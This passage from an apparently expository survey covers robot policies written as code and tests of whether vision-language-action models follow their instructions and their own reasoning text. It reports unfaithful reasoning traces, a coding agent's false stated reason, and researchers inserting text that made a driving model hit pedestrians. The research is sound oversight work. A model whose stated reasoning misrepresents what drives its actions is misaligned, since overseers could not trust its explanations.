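The agent can at least state its reasons in its programs' comments. Kang and colleagues publish two programs for opening the bottom drawer of a cabinet. One agent had no demonstrations and gave up after 33 versions. In a comment at the top of its program, it wrote that the robot can't grip the handle because its hand is taller than the 48-millimetre gap underneath. The other agent had recordings of people opening the middle drawer. Its program puts the open fingertips on top of the handle and drags outwards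 and down, and it opened the bottom drawer 50 times out of 50.

So the first comment gives a precise reason based on measurements, but its conclusion is false. The second program's comments are more useful because they connect the downward drag to the recordings and explain why an ordinary grip fails. But they don't explain why the program tilts the gripper by 20 degrees, when the demonstrators' tilts ranged from 15 to 36.

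*RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a single demonstration, which makes the intended goal even more ambiguous. If someone pushes a box 12 centimetres until it lines up with an opening, the recording fits both "push it 12 centimetres" and "push it until it lines up". The paper's agent writes programs in terms of relations between objects, so it would aim for the second. It also tests the program in simulated variations of the scene, where a fixed distance would often fail.

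In RAPID, each step of the program has a readable description. The one for flipping an object against a fixture lists the objects involved, the angle required and the conditions for success, such as the object coming to rest near the fixture. The movement itself comes from an optimiser, not the program. The optimiser tries many movements in a simulated copy of the scene and searches for the one with the best score. A reader can see how the robot scores its options but, as with a motion planner, can't tell which path it will take.

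On eight tasks that involve pushing, flipping and toppling, RAPID succeeded in 75.9% of new scenes, compared with 14.6% for CaP-Agent0, a coding agent from the CaP-X project. Without the simulated variations, RAPID's success rate fell to 53.2%. But the agent that writes the program also writes the success conditions and decides which variations preserve the task, so these tests may not reveal that it has misunderstood what the person was doing. The reported success rates are better evidence, because Liu and colleagues scored the programs by criteria that the agent never saw.

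Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to ask for a demonstration after a failed attempt. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes a coding agent that can do this when it may have located the error in its program but has no workable alternative. A person then guides the robot's arms through the task, and the agent restructures the program using the order of the actions and the role of each arm. A demonstration that addresses a specific difficulty should be easier to interpret than one recorded in advance.

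### Pixel Code Policy

The most ambitious of these systems removes neural networks from the running policy altogether. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Code Policy*, give a coding agent 50 demonstrations of a task and a general prompt that is the same for every task. The agent gets no description of the task, so it has to infer the goal from the recordings as well. (The system has no connection with the household robot Pixel.)

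The finished program has three parts, which run every time the robot needs new commands:

- perceive: z = f(o, memory)
- plan: (k, new memory) = g(z, s, memory)
- move: next 16 actions = hₖ(z, s; φ)

Here o is the camera image, s is the robot's state, k is the current stage of the task, and φ is a set of fitted numbers.

**Perceive** measures only what the movement requires. It uses older computer vision methods, such as finding regions of a certain colour or the place that best matches a stored image patch. The program for inserting a small pin finds the hole by matching a patch, then computes the direction the pin is pointing. In another task, a person hides a ball under one of three cups and shuffles them, and the program tracks the cups from image to image.

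**Plan** checks what has been achieved and chooses the next stage. It can also store information the camera no longer shows, such as which cup hides the ball. When a person keeps taking a toy out of a container, the program puts the toy back and tries again if it is still on the table.

**Move** computes the next 16 positions for the arms and grippers, or about one second of movement. To do this, the agent can fit a formula that turns measurements into positions, average the demonstrations that most resemble the current scene, or shift one demonstration to where the object is now.

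To choose between programs, the agent sets some demonstrations aside. It fits the numbers on the rest and looks for code c that does well on the ones it set aside:

min_c L(c, φ_c; D_held), where φ_c = argmin_φ L(c, φ; D_fit)

L adds up the differences between the program's actions and the demonstrator's. With 50 demonstrations, the agent might fit the numbers on 40 and test the code on the other 10. A program that only memorised the 40 would do badly on the 10. The agent also checks whether the program finds the right features and stages in the held-out recordings, then revises the code. Once the code stops changing, the agent refits the numbers on all 50 demonstrations.

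The agent wrote three programs for each task, and Jiang, Hong and colleagues picked the one that did best in validation trials. In 20 new trials per task, they then compared it with a version of π0.5 that they had trained further on demonstrations of the real-world tasks. For RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, they used π0.5's published results.

| Test | Pixel Code Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
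| Inserting a small pin | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Matching mahjong tiles | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Turning a layer of a Rubik's cube | 13 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Folding a towel | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Average over 15 real tasks | 84.7% | 41.7% |
| Average over 50 RoboTwin tasks | 78.2% | 70.7% |

These strong results show that a readable policy need not perform worse than a neural one, but π0.5 still did better on 18 of the 50 RoboTwin tasks, including placing a pair of shoes (70% against 32%). The real-world average also leaves out a sixteenth task, tying a knot. The program for that task never succeeded until the agent received feedback about its failures, which raised the success rate to 55%.

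The programs need a fair number of demonstrations. For inserting the pin, success rose from 0% with one demonstration to 50% with ten and 95% with 50. With one, the agent couldn't check whether a visual feature would still work when the objects moved. With ten, it found better features but still couldn't fit the movement accurately enough. This is a single task, but it fits the general problem that a small set of recordings can be explained in many ways.

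### How readable are these programs?

Jiang, Hong and colleagues present interpretability as one of their main contributions. The programs are small enough to inspect, with a median of 320 lines for the RoboTwin tasks, excluding blank lines and comments. If the robot misses the hole, an engineer can check whether the program located the hole wrongly, was in the wrong stage or computed the wrong movement, which can't be done as neatly with a neural policy.

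The fitted numbers are harder to interpret. On the two-armed robots, each call returns 16 steps with 16 values each, or 256 numbers. A formula that computes them from ten measurements needs 2,560 coefficients, none of them explained. The program loads these coefficients from separate files, so they aren't included in the count of 320 lines. Similarly, a stored image patch shows what the program searches for, but not why the agent chose that patch.

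Some methods for computing movements are easier to explain. If the program averages similar demonstrations, a reader can find out which ones influenced the movement most. The explanation would then be something like "the robot moved this way because people did so when the pin was in nearly the same place". This is a true account of where the movement came from, though it doesn't give the demonstrator's reason either.

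The program also leaves out how the agent chose its features. The agent may have tried several and kept the one with the smallest error, but only that one appears in the code. The prompt does include an instruction to write a separate report on the inferred goals, the features and their reliability, and the known limitations. This report could be very helpful, but it doesn't control the robot, and the comment about the drawer handle shows that an agent's written reasons can be wrong.

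Jiang, Hong and colleagues analyse several programs but report no study in which other people read them. Their best evidence that the code is usable is that the coding agent adapted existing programs to new conditions. After one more demonstration, it changed the program for finding the hidden ball to work in a dark room with a moving light. It also extended a digit-copying program to handwritten letters, given only a text instruction.

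Another of these adaptations shows how readable code can help when demonstrations are ambiguous. Every original recording of towel folding used a dark-blue towel, and the program found the towel by its colour. The held-out demonstrations used the same towel, so they could not reveal the problem. A neural network could have learned the same shortcut, but an engineer could spot it in the program before anyone tried a different towel. A call like `segment("towel")`, in the style of Code as Policies, would have hidden the shortcut. After one demonstration with a light-blue towel, the agent replaced the colour rule with one that separates the cloth from the background. The new program also folded a green towel, which hadn't appeared in any demonstration.

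## Whether the robot does what the instruction says

In the towel-folding program, an engineer could see that the robot was looking for dark blue. A neural executor can learn the same kind of shortcut without anyone noticing. It may pick up the cup because it recognises the table, and not because of the logged instruction "pick up the cup". The instruction explains the movement only if a different instruction would have led to a different movement.

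### The swap test

The most direct check is to give the executor a counterfactual instruction, a different one that it could also carry out in the same scene. In the notation for latent language policies, this means comparing E(a | m, o) with E(a | m′, o), where m′ is the new instruction and the observation o stays the same.

Suppose a cup and a bowl are both within reach. The robot does ten runs with "pick up the cup" and ten with "pick up the bowl", always from the same starting position. If it takes the named object every time, the instruction determines which object it takes. If it takes the cup in all 20 runs, the instruction didn't affect its choice, so the log of the first ten runs was accurate but didn't explain why it took the cup. Recording which object the gripper touches, as well as whether the task succeeds, helps because a robot that is told to pick up the bowl, reaches for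 it and drops it was still following the instruction.

Deleting or garbling the instruction is a weaker test than naming a different object. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the nouns in LIBERO's instructions with random ones. On the part of the benchmark that varies the objects, π0.5 still completed the original task 96.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% with the original instructions. With an unrelated sentence, it succeeded 64.9% of the time. This drop shows that the words have some effect, but not that the robot would go to a different object if told to. When the instruction named another object in the scene, π0.5 went for that object in 13.0% of trials and for the original one in 86.5%.

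### Three models on LIBERO-CF

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turns the swap test into a benchmark called LIBERO-CF. It keeps LIBERO's scenes but assigns them 50 new tasks. Some involve objects that were only in the background during training, some involve several steps, and some involve objects that were absent from the LIBERO fine-tuning data. Each model had 50 trials per task.

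The researchers also tested three models on the ordinary benchmark with the instructions removed. Unlike the masked model of Lian and colleagues, these had been trained with instructions.

| Success rate | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIBERO | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary LIBERO, no instruction | 69.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% |
| LIBERO-CF, new task completed | 0.4% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
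| LIBERO-CF, old training task completed | 78.6% | 45.0% | 60.9% |

π0 shows why deletion can mislead. It mostly fails without an instruction, which could suggest that it listens carefully. But when it gets an instruction for a new task, it completes the old one 45.0% of the time. An empty instruction is unlike anything in its training and may simply disrupt it.

Some failures probably occurred because the models understood the new instructions but lacked the skill to carry them out. That doesn't explain why they so often completed the old task instead. π0.5 touched the object named in the new instruction in 30.8% of trials and the object from the old task in 65.6%.

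In another experiment, Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from the scenes where the new targets had been background objects. Averaged over the three models, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The familiar object therefore seems to have drawn the arm away from the named object, although some of the improvement may have come from having one fewer wrong object to grasp.

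The researchers found the same problem on a real arm. They trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one each of picking up the left and right cups. When told to pick up the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in eight of ten trials. For another scene, they recorded 20 demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray, but only one of putting just the apple there. When told to put only the apple on the tray, the robot added the banana in eight of ten trials. A log containing only the instruction would not record the extra step.

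Newer models have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues also tested GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, and two world-action models, which learn to predict both how the scene will change and which actions to take. In simulation, all three went for the named object in less than 2% of trials. On real robots, GR00T N1.7 completed the requested task 3.3% of the time and the original task 90.8%.

### Why the image can outweigh the words

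Fang and colleagues explain these failures using Bayes' rule. With the normalising term that Lian and colleagues include, it reads

E(a | m, o) = P(a | o) · P(m | a, o) / P(m | o)

P(a | o) is the probability of an action in this scene before anyone gives an instruction. P(m | a, o) measures how well the instruction fits that action. The denominator is the same for every action and makes the probabilities add up to one.

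Suppose that 98 out of 100 recordings of a table show someone picking up the cup, and the other two show someone picking up the bowl. Before any instruction, a model trained on these recordings gives the two actions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Someone then tells the robot to pick up the bowl. The model matches words to actions fairly well, so it gives this instruction a probability of 0.9 if the action is reaching for the bowl and 0.1 if it is reaching for the cup. Multiplying gives 0.018 for the bowl and 0.098 for the cup. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the robot reaches for the bowl with a probability of only 0.16. The instruction would have to be 49 times more probable under the bowl action than under the cup action to make the two actions equally likely.

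If all the recordings show the cup and have the same label, the image predicts the instruction perfectly. P(m | a, o) and P(m | o) then both equal 1 for the recorded actions, and the policy reduces to P(a | o), which doesn't depend on the instruction. Fang and colleagues call this reliance on the scene a vision shortcut. The formula explains why collecting more recordings of the same task doesn't help, although the network doesn't actually calculate these terms.

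The data isn't the only cause. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that models trained on the same demonstrations can differ substantially in how much they rely on such shortcuts. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA, a small VLA, was enough to change its robustness.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem

When a scene has only one task, a robot can succeed in every trial by recognising the scene and ignoring the instruction, so its success doesn't show that it follows the instruction.

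Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a dataset leaves for the instruction to determine. Their "scene entropy" is the average uncertainty about the task, in bits, once the initial scene is known:

H(T | S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here, s is a scene, t is a task, and the probabilities are their frequencies in the training data. A scene with one task adds nothing to the entropy. LIBERO has a scene entropy of 0.880 bits. Nearly all of it comes from ten of its 40 tasks, which share one scene and contribute ¼ × log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits. RoboFollow, the benchmark that Guo and colleagues built, has 75 tasks in six kinds of scene and an entropy of 3.782 bits, equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks per scene.

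The models' results without instructions fit this measure. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 10.0% of the time on the ten LIBERO tasks that share a scene, but 98.2% of the time on the part that varies the objects. Other benchmarks have the same weakness, in that a model can do almost as well without instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, Lian and colleagues' model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

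### When the robot responds to the words but goes to the wrong place

Passing a simple swap test doesn't show that a robot understands the instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, gave six VLAs new instructions in familiar scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT always went to the location of the scene's original task. π0 changed direction when the instruction changed, but in 197 of 200 trials it went to where the newly requested object had been in that object's training scenes, even though a different object was now there.

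Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. The words do affect the movement, but the robot uses them to pick a location it has memorised. If a robot told to "pick up the butter" goes to the butter's old location, it would still pass a test that only checks whether its behaviour changes with the instruction.

This may also explain some of Jiang and colleagues' results. In the LIBERO tasks they used, the target was in one of only two positions. The new and original targets must sometimes have shared a position in training. In those cases, a robot that went to where the new target had been in training would seem to be still doing the original task.

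*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related failure. GR00T N1.6 had to choose between two objects. It chose correctly 100% of the time when the instruction gave a position, but 5% of the time when it gave a colour. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the colour word had a strong effect on its choice, but the wrong one. The model had apparently learned to respond to the word "red" with a particular movement, such as moving down, wherever the red object was.

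A more complete test therefore also moves the objects. When Zhang and colleagues switched the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same, five of the six VLAs went to the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 trials. The sixth, π0.5, went there in 121 of 200 trials and to the requested object in 42.

A similar study, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), classified 381 runs of π0.5 in which the instruction or scene had been changed. In 52%, the robot carried out the original task, and in 15%, another task from its training. Only 4% were incoherent. Even while doing the wrong thing, the robot used vision to make small corrections to its movements. In nine runs, the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction with another object, then moved that other object a little further. Each time, the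 robot followed it instead of the named object. A smooth, well-aimed grasp is therefore poor evidence that the robot chose an object because the instruction named it.

### Strengthening the instruction while the robot runs

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy called Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG). At each step, the system computes one action with the instruction and another without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

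a_CAG = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

If ω is 1, the result is the model's usual action. The researchers used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT.

Suppose the familiar cup is on the robot's left and the bowl is on its right. Without an instruction, the model would move the gripper 8 cm to the left (−8). With "pick up the bowl", it would move the gripper 2 cm to the left (−2). The instruction has shifted the movement 6 cm to the right, but the gripper is still heading towards the cup. With ω = 1.5, the result is −8 + 1.5 × 6 = +1, so the gripper moves 1 cm towards the bowl. With ω = 3, it moves 10 cm towards the bowl. If the instruction had made no difference to the movement, CAG would have no effect at any value of ω.

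The action without an instruction can come from the same model with its instruction removed, which needs no further training, or from a separate model trained only on images, which worked better. With the separate model, π0.5 completed the new task in 21.7% of LIBERO-CF trials, up from 13.2%, and the old task in 36.2%, down from 60.9%. The old task's completion rate fell by far more than the new task's rose, so the robot presumably finished neither in many trials. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

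On the real arm, CAG raised the success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. But when told to take the left cup, the robot still went for the middle one in seven of ten trials. CAG also increases the time to compute each series of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and it makes movements less accurate if ω is too high. Fang and colleagues note that CAG can't create a skill the model lacks.

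Zhang and colleagues tested the version of CAG without extra training and found that it lowered π0.5's success on ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. It helped on LIBERO-CF, but not when objects had moved. When the target was alphabet soup, the gripper first closed on the soup in 21 of 50 trials without CAG and in 5 of 50 with it. The instruction was steering the arm towards the soup's old location, and CAG strengthened that effect.

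The researchers blocked different connections inside π0.5 to separate the useful effect of the instruction's words from the harmful one. The words can influence the movement through the model's representation of the image, which helps it find the named object, or they can influence it directly. Blocking the route through the image reduced correct reaches from 29 to 0 out of 200, while blocking the direct route increased them to 64, so the direct route was mostly carrying the memorised location.

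Their own remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance, strengthens one effect and removes the other:

ṽ = v + 5 · v_image − v_direct

π0.5 produces a movement by repeatedly adjusting random numbers, and v is its usual adjustment. The other two terms are the changes in v caused by each route. On LIBERO's object tasks with the objects moved, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the ordinary tasks fell only slightly, to 95.2%. It didn't help with barbecue sauce, which the model couldn't reliably find by name in the first place.

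### Changing what the robot learns from

Another approach is to train the model on data in which the scene no longer predicts the task. Even a few demonstrations can help. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of each familiar task and zero, one or two of each alternative task. On four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 trials respectively. When they also used CAG, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30.

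Collecting demonstrations of every possible task isn't practical, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates alternative instructions and actions from existing recordings. If a robot turned right towards a hallway, a vision-language model given the image might output "go to the door" and a simple command such as "turn left". A smaller policy, trained only on such simple commands, then produces the movement. The dataset now contains the same image with two instructions and two different actions, so the image alone no longer determines what to do.

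The method works even though human judges rated only about 70% of the alternative labels as correct. In tests with a real robot arm and distracting objects on the table, the VLA trained with these labels succeeded about twice as often as one trained without them. Without distractors, the two performed similarly, as one would expect if the standard VLA had been inferring the task from the scene.

This kind of data is harder to use at scale. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) raised success on a new instruction from 0% to 90% when they trained on a single added task, but only to 28% with many.

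A model trained on several instructions for one image can still memorise a location for each instruction. To prevent this, the training data must include scenes where the same instruction requires different movements. Chen and colleagues create such examples by mirroring or shifting a simulated scene and replaying the demonstration to match. When they trained the model on each original together with its altered version, success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, they compared two training sets of 400 demonstrations each. The model succeeded at unfamiliar positions in 3 of 40 trials with one set and in 35 of 40 with the other, which had varied layouts.

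The altered scenes have to look different from the originals. When Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, so the model was learning two different movements for what looked like the same situation. Its success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Changing the training objective instead of the data has had mixed results. LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, rewards the model for actions that make the instruction easier to guess than it is from the image alone. This raised average success on one set of unfamiliar simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. On RoboFollow, however, Guo and colleagues found that when objects changed places, the robot chose the right target or action 6.3% of the time both with and without LangForce.

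Guo and colleagues also tried classifier-free guidance, the technique behind CAG, with π0.5. At a strength of 1.5, it reduced correct choices on the training tasks from 93.6% to 43.6%. They think this is because a RoboFollow scene has many possible tasks. Without an instruction, the model can only guess among them, so subtracting its guess adds noise.

RoboFollow also shows the limits of training on many tasks per scene. In scenes with several similar objects, where the instruction had to specify a position, π0.5 learned to choose correctly 99.1% of the time. This fell to 45.5% when the objects changed places. The model had to use the words during training, but it evidently hadn't learned their meaning well enough to apply them to a new arrangement.

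More varied data may eventually fix much of this. Ai and colleagues built scenes where the training data strongly favoured one behaviour, and report that π0.7 followed instructions to do something else much better than earlier models did.

### How much a matching log is worth

These results matter for two-level systems because the executor is often a VLA of the kind these studies tested, such as π0 in Hi Robot.

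A successful pickup in a familiar scene can be very weak evidence that the executor follows its instructions. On LIBERO's object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT had success rates of 98.4% with instructions and 98.2% without. Suppose someone reading a log thinks it equally likely that the executor follows the words or just recognises the scene, then sees an instruction to pick up the soup followed by a success. If those rates are roughly the probabilities of success in each case, the reader's confidence that the executor follows the words should rise from 50% to 50.05%. Even after 100 independent successes, it should be only about 55%.

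A single trial with a swapped instruction gives much stronger evidence. Suppose a robot that follows the words would touch the newly named object 90% of the time, and one that follows the scene would touch it 2% of the time, as OpenVLA-OFT did on the object tasks in LIBERO-CF. Seeing the robot touch the right object once would raise a reader's confidence that it follows the words from 50% to about 98%, provided the object wasn't in a location the robot could have memorised.

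Ordinary logs contain few such cases, because an instructor that learned from the same recordings as the executor will mostly send the usual instruction. The most informative entries record something unusual, such as a user interrupting with "that's not trash" or an operator telling RT-H to move away from the jar. To use these entries, a reader also needs video or a record of which object the gripper touched.

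Engineers can try other instructions on recorded images without moving the robot, but this is only a preliminary check. When Jiang and colleagues named a different object in the scene, the action predictions inside all four models changed, yet the robots still mostly went to the original object. To find out whether a change in the predicted actions is large enough to matter, engineers have to let the robot run until it touches something.

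## Reasoning text that a robot writes before it acts

Hi Robot's instructor and executor are separate networks, so engineers can give the executor a different command and watch what it does. In many newer VLAs, one network does both jobs. It receives the images and the user's instruction, writes a passage about the scene and the next step, and then outputs an action. This passage is a reasoning trace. If z is the trace and o is everything the network receives, the policy is

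π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

A policy that writes reasoning text before it acts has the same form as a latent language policy, with the reasoning text in place of the message. As in RT-H, the network also has the user's request and the image when it computes the action, so it could ignore the text it has just written.

### How robots came to write reasoning text

Language models often do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this technique to robots. Its VLA describes its plan, the current subtask, the movement and what is visible before predicting an action. Robot recordings contain no such text, so the researchers added it afterwards using other pretrained models. Like the requests invented for Hi Robot's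 training, this text may not reflect the demonstrator's reasons.

The action model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts. The paper shows traces that contain a next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and a description of the motion, such as "left arm moves forward". Once the hand holds the ball, the model changes the next step to putting it in a bag, without a separate success detector. Turning this mode on clearly improved the robots' progress on tasks with several steps. The team's explanation is that turning a long task into short phrases, and then into movements, is easier than going straight from the task to movements.

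So writing the text helps the robot act. This doesn't support the team's claim of transparency, because text can improve a policy's actions without describing how the policy chose them.

### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that explains

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. They study driving, where the action is a path for the next few seconds. Reasoning could be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to write about traffic could give a network better internal features for driving, even if the path never depends on the sentence it writes.

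Reasoning text doesn't always improve a robot's performance. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a manipulation policy to imitate reasoning text, then changed the conditions in which it had to act. Its performance fell by 32.0 percentage points, almost the same as the 31.6 points for a policy without text. They found that the text helped only after further training with a reward for completing the task.

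Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens when someone overwrites part of the trace. Their traces have three steps: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃), such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". Ideally, each step depends only on the one before it, and the path depends only on the manoeuvre. If someone replaces step k with zₖ′, written do(zₖ = zₖ′), a faithful policy satisfies

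p(a | do(zₖ = zₖ′), o, earlier steps) = E[ p(a | z₃) ]

where E averages over the manoeuvres that follow from the replacement. If the manoeuvre itself is replaced, this becomes

p(a | do(z₃ = "turn right"), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃ = "turn right")

If the network sees a straight road and writes "lane keeping", and an engineer changes this to "turn right", the car's path must turn right. The image must not be able to bring the path back into the lane except through the text.

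Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a usable policy, because the right-hand side doesn't include the camera image, and "turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is. A more practical test is whether the policy's path follows the new manoeuvre while the policy uses the image for details such as the kerb's position.

Such tests are hard to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues use consistency as a substitute. They check five pairs:

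- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

A trace passes only if all five pairs are consistent. Foutter and colleagues argue that a faithful policy would always pass, given a perfect judge, so a failure is evidence against faithfulness. But passing doesn't establish faithfulness. Suppose one network writes "red light, so stop" and brakes because of that sentence, while another brakes directly from the image and separately writes the same sentence. Both would pass every check. To distinguish them, someone would have to change the sentence to "green light, so continue" and see which car still brakes.

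### Rewarding consistency

Foutter and colleagues first examined Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA driving models that write a short explanation before planning a path. On 200 driving samples, they compared a version trained only on annotated demonstrations with one that was also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at the image and both explanations and judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

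The version trained with reinforcement learning improved its sideways accuracy most reliably when it also gave the better explanation. But its paths often improved when neither version's explanation fitted the scene, and even when the earlier version's explanation was better, so better driving did not guarantee better reasoning text.

However, this is weak evidence that the network ignores its text. Some categories contain few samples, and training may have improved how the network carries out the same sentence, just as an executor can get better at "pick up the cup" without any change to the instructor. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive.

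They then trained a driving model of their own to write more consistent traces. To score the traces, they built a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates the probability that each of the five pairs is consistent. The training objective is to maximise

E[ −(path error) + Σ λᵤᵥ · log c(u, v) ]

where c(u, v) is Pinocchio's probability for a pair and λᵤᵥ is that pair's weight. Training used about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States. On about 20,000 from Germany, the results were:

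| Training after imitation | Path error (lower is better) | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward for path accuracy and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Adding Pinocchio to the reward made the traces much more consistent and the paths slightly less accurate than rewarding path accuracy alone. But Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and judged the final traces, so the policy may partly have learned to write traces that Gemini scores highly. Gemini's labels did agree with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. A more basic problem is that a policy can raise its score by writing text that fits the path it would have chosen anyway.

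In another test, the researchers used Gemini to paint hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 driving scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio produced text and a path that were both appropriate and agreed with each other in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. Their model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and its reasoning in only 18.2%, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted to something its text didn't account for.

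### Overwriting the text

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) carried out the overwriting test in *VLADriveBench*, which covers three driving models in the CARLA simulator. Of the three, ORION's text matched its driving best overall. When the text called for speeding up or slowing down, the car's planned speed usually agreed. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. On average, this shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres.

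ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but not through what the text means. A reader who checked only whether the text matched the driving would have trusted the wrong model.

Alpamayo 1.5's text matched its driving less well but influenced it more. Inserted text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the planned path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. The CARLA simulator looks different from the real roads in Alpamayo's training data, which probably makes the model rely on text more than it normally would. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper bound.

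On one suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four runs while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time, so the imaginary obstacles were evidently part of why it had stopped. Yet its text would fail Foutter and colleagues' first check, because it doesn't match the image. They argue that faithful policies always pass, but they assume that each step follows sensibly from the one before. This excludes cases where a mistaken reason did drive the action.

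Text with this much influence can also be dangerous. With its own text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time for a pedestrian near the kerb, a pedestrian in the middle of the road and a car blocking the lane. When the researchers kept inserting text saying the road was clear, it hit the first pedestrian in four of four trials and the second in three of four, but still stopped for the car.

The same model looks less faithful on real driving recordings. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that changing the decision in its text moved its path only 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. When its text mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than guessing. The measure may partly explain this result, since it would count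 a slight nudge to the left on a road that bends right as a mismatch. Another model, AutoVLA, went to the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but deleting its text changed its path more than reversing the decision did. As with ORION, its path matched its text well but changed little when the meaning of the text changed.

For robot arms, the answer depends on what the text has to supply. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested DeepThinkVLA on ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so the image can't show which task the user wants. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the trace or both:

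| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, a correct trace restored more than half of the lost success. The information about the right task must have come from the trace, since neither the image nor the instruction identified it. On the other parts of LIBERO, where language alone doesn't determine the goal, replacing the names in the trace lowered the success rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

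*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) left the instruction correct and found that changing or removing the trace had almost no effect on success. Over 100 episodes, DeepThinkVLA succeeded 86% of the time with its own trace, 89% with a corrected one, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no trace, differences that could be due to chance. When its trace stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper's fingers moved that way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. The researchers measured only the next ten steps, so some of these intentions may have been for later, but anyone using the trace to predict the gripper's next movement would usually have been wrong.

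These two studies are consistent with each other if the policy uses its trace mainly as a second copy of the instruction. The trace can then influence which object the robot goes for, but it is a poor predictor of the gripper's next movement.

This also affects whether correcting the text is worthwhile. Karnik and colleagues built a system that detects when a trace is going wrong and steers it towards more accurate wording. For Alpamayo 1.5, the system raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the collision rate in 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. For DeepThinkVLA, it raised the accuracy of statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the task success rate didn't improve.

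### Choosing actions that match the text

If a robot's movements don't follow its text, a separate program can reject the movements that don't fit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, do this with a manipulation policy based on π0. The policy writes its whole plan, what it has finished and what it needs to do now, such as picking up the soup. The system then takes three steps:

1. It draws ten possible action sequences from the policy.
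2. It runs each in a simulator, up to the point where the policy would write its next piece of text.
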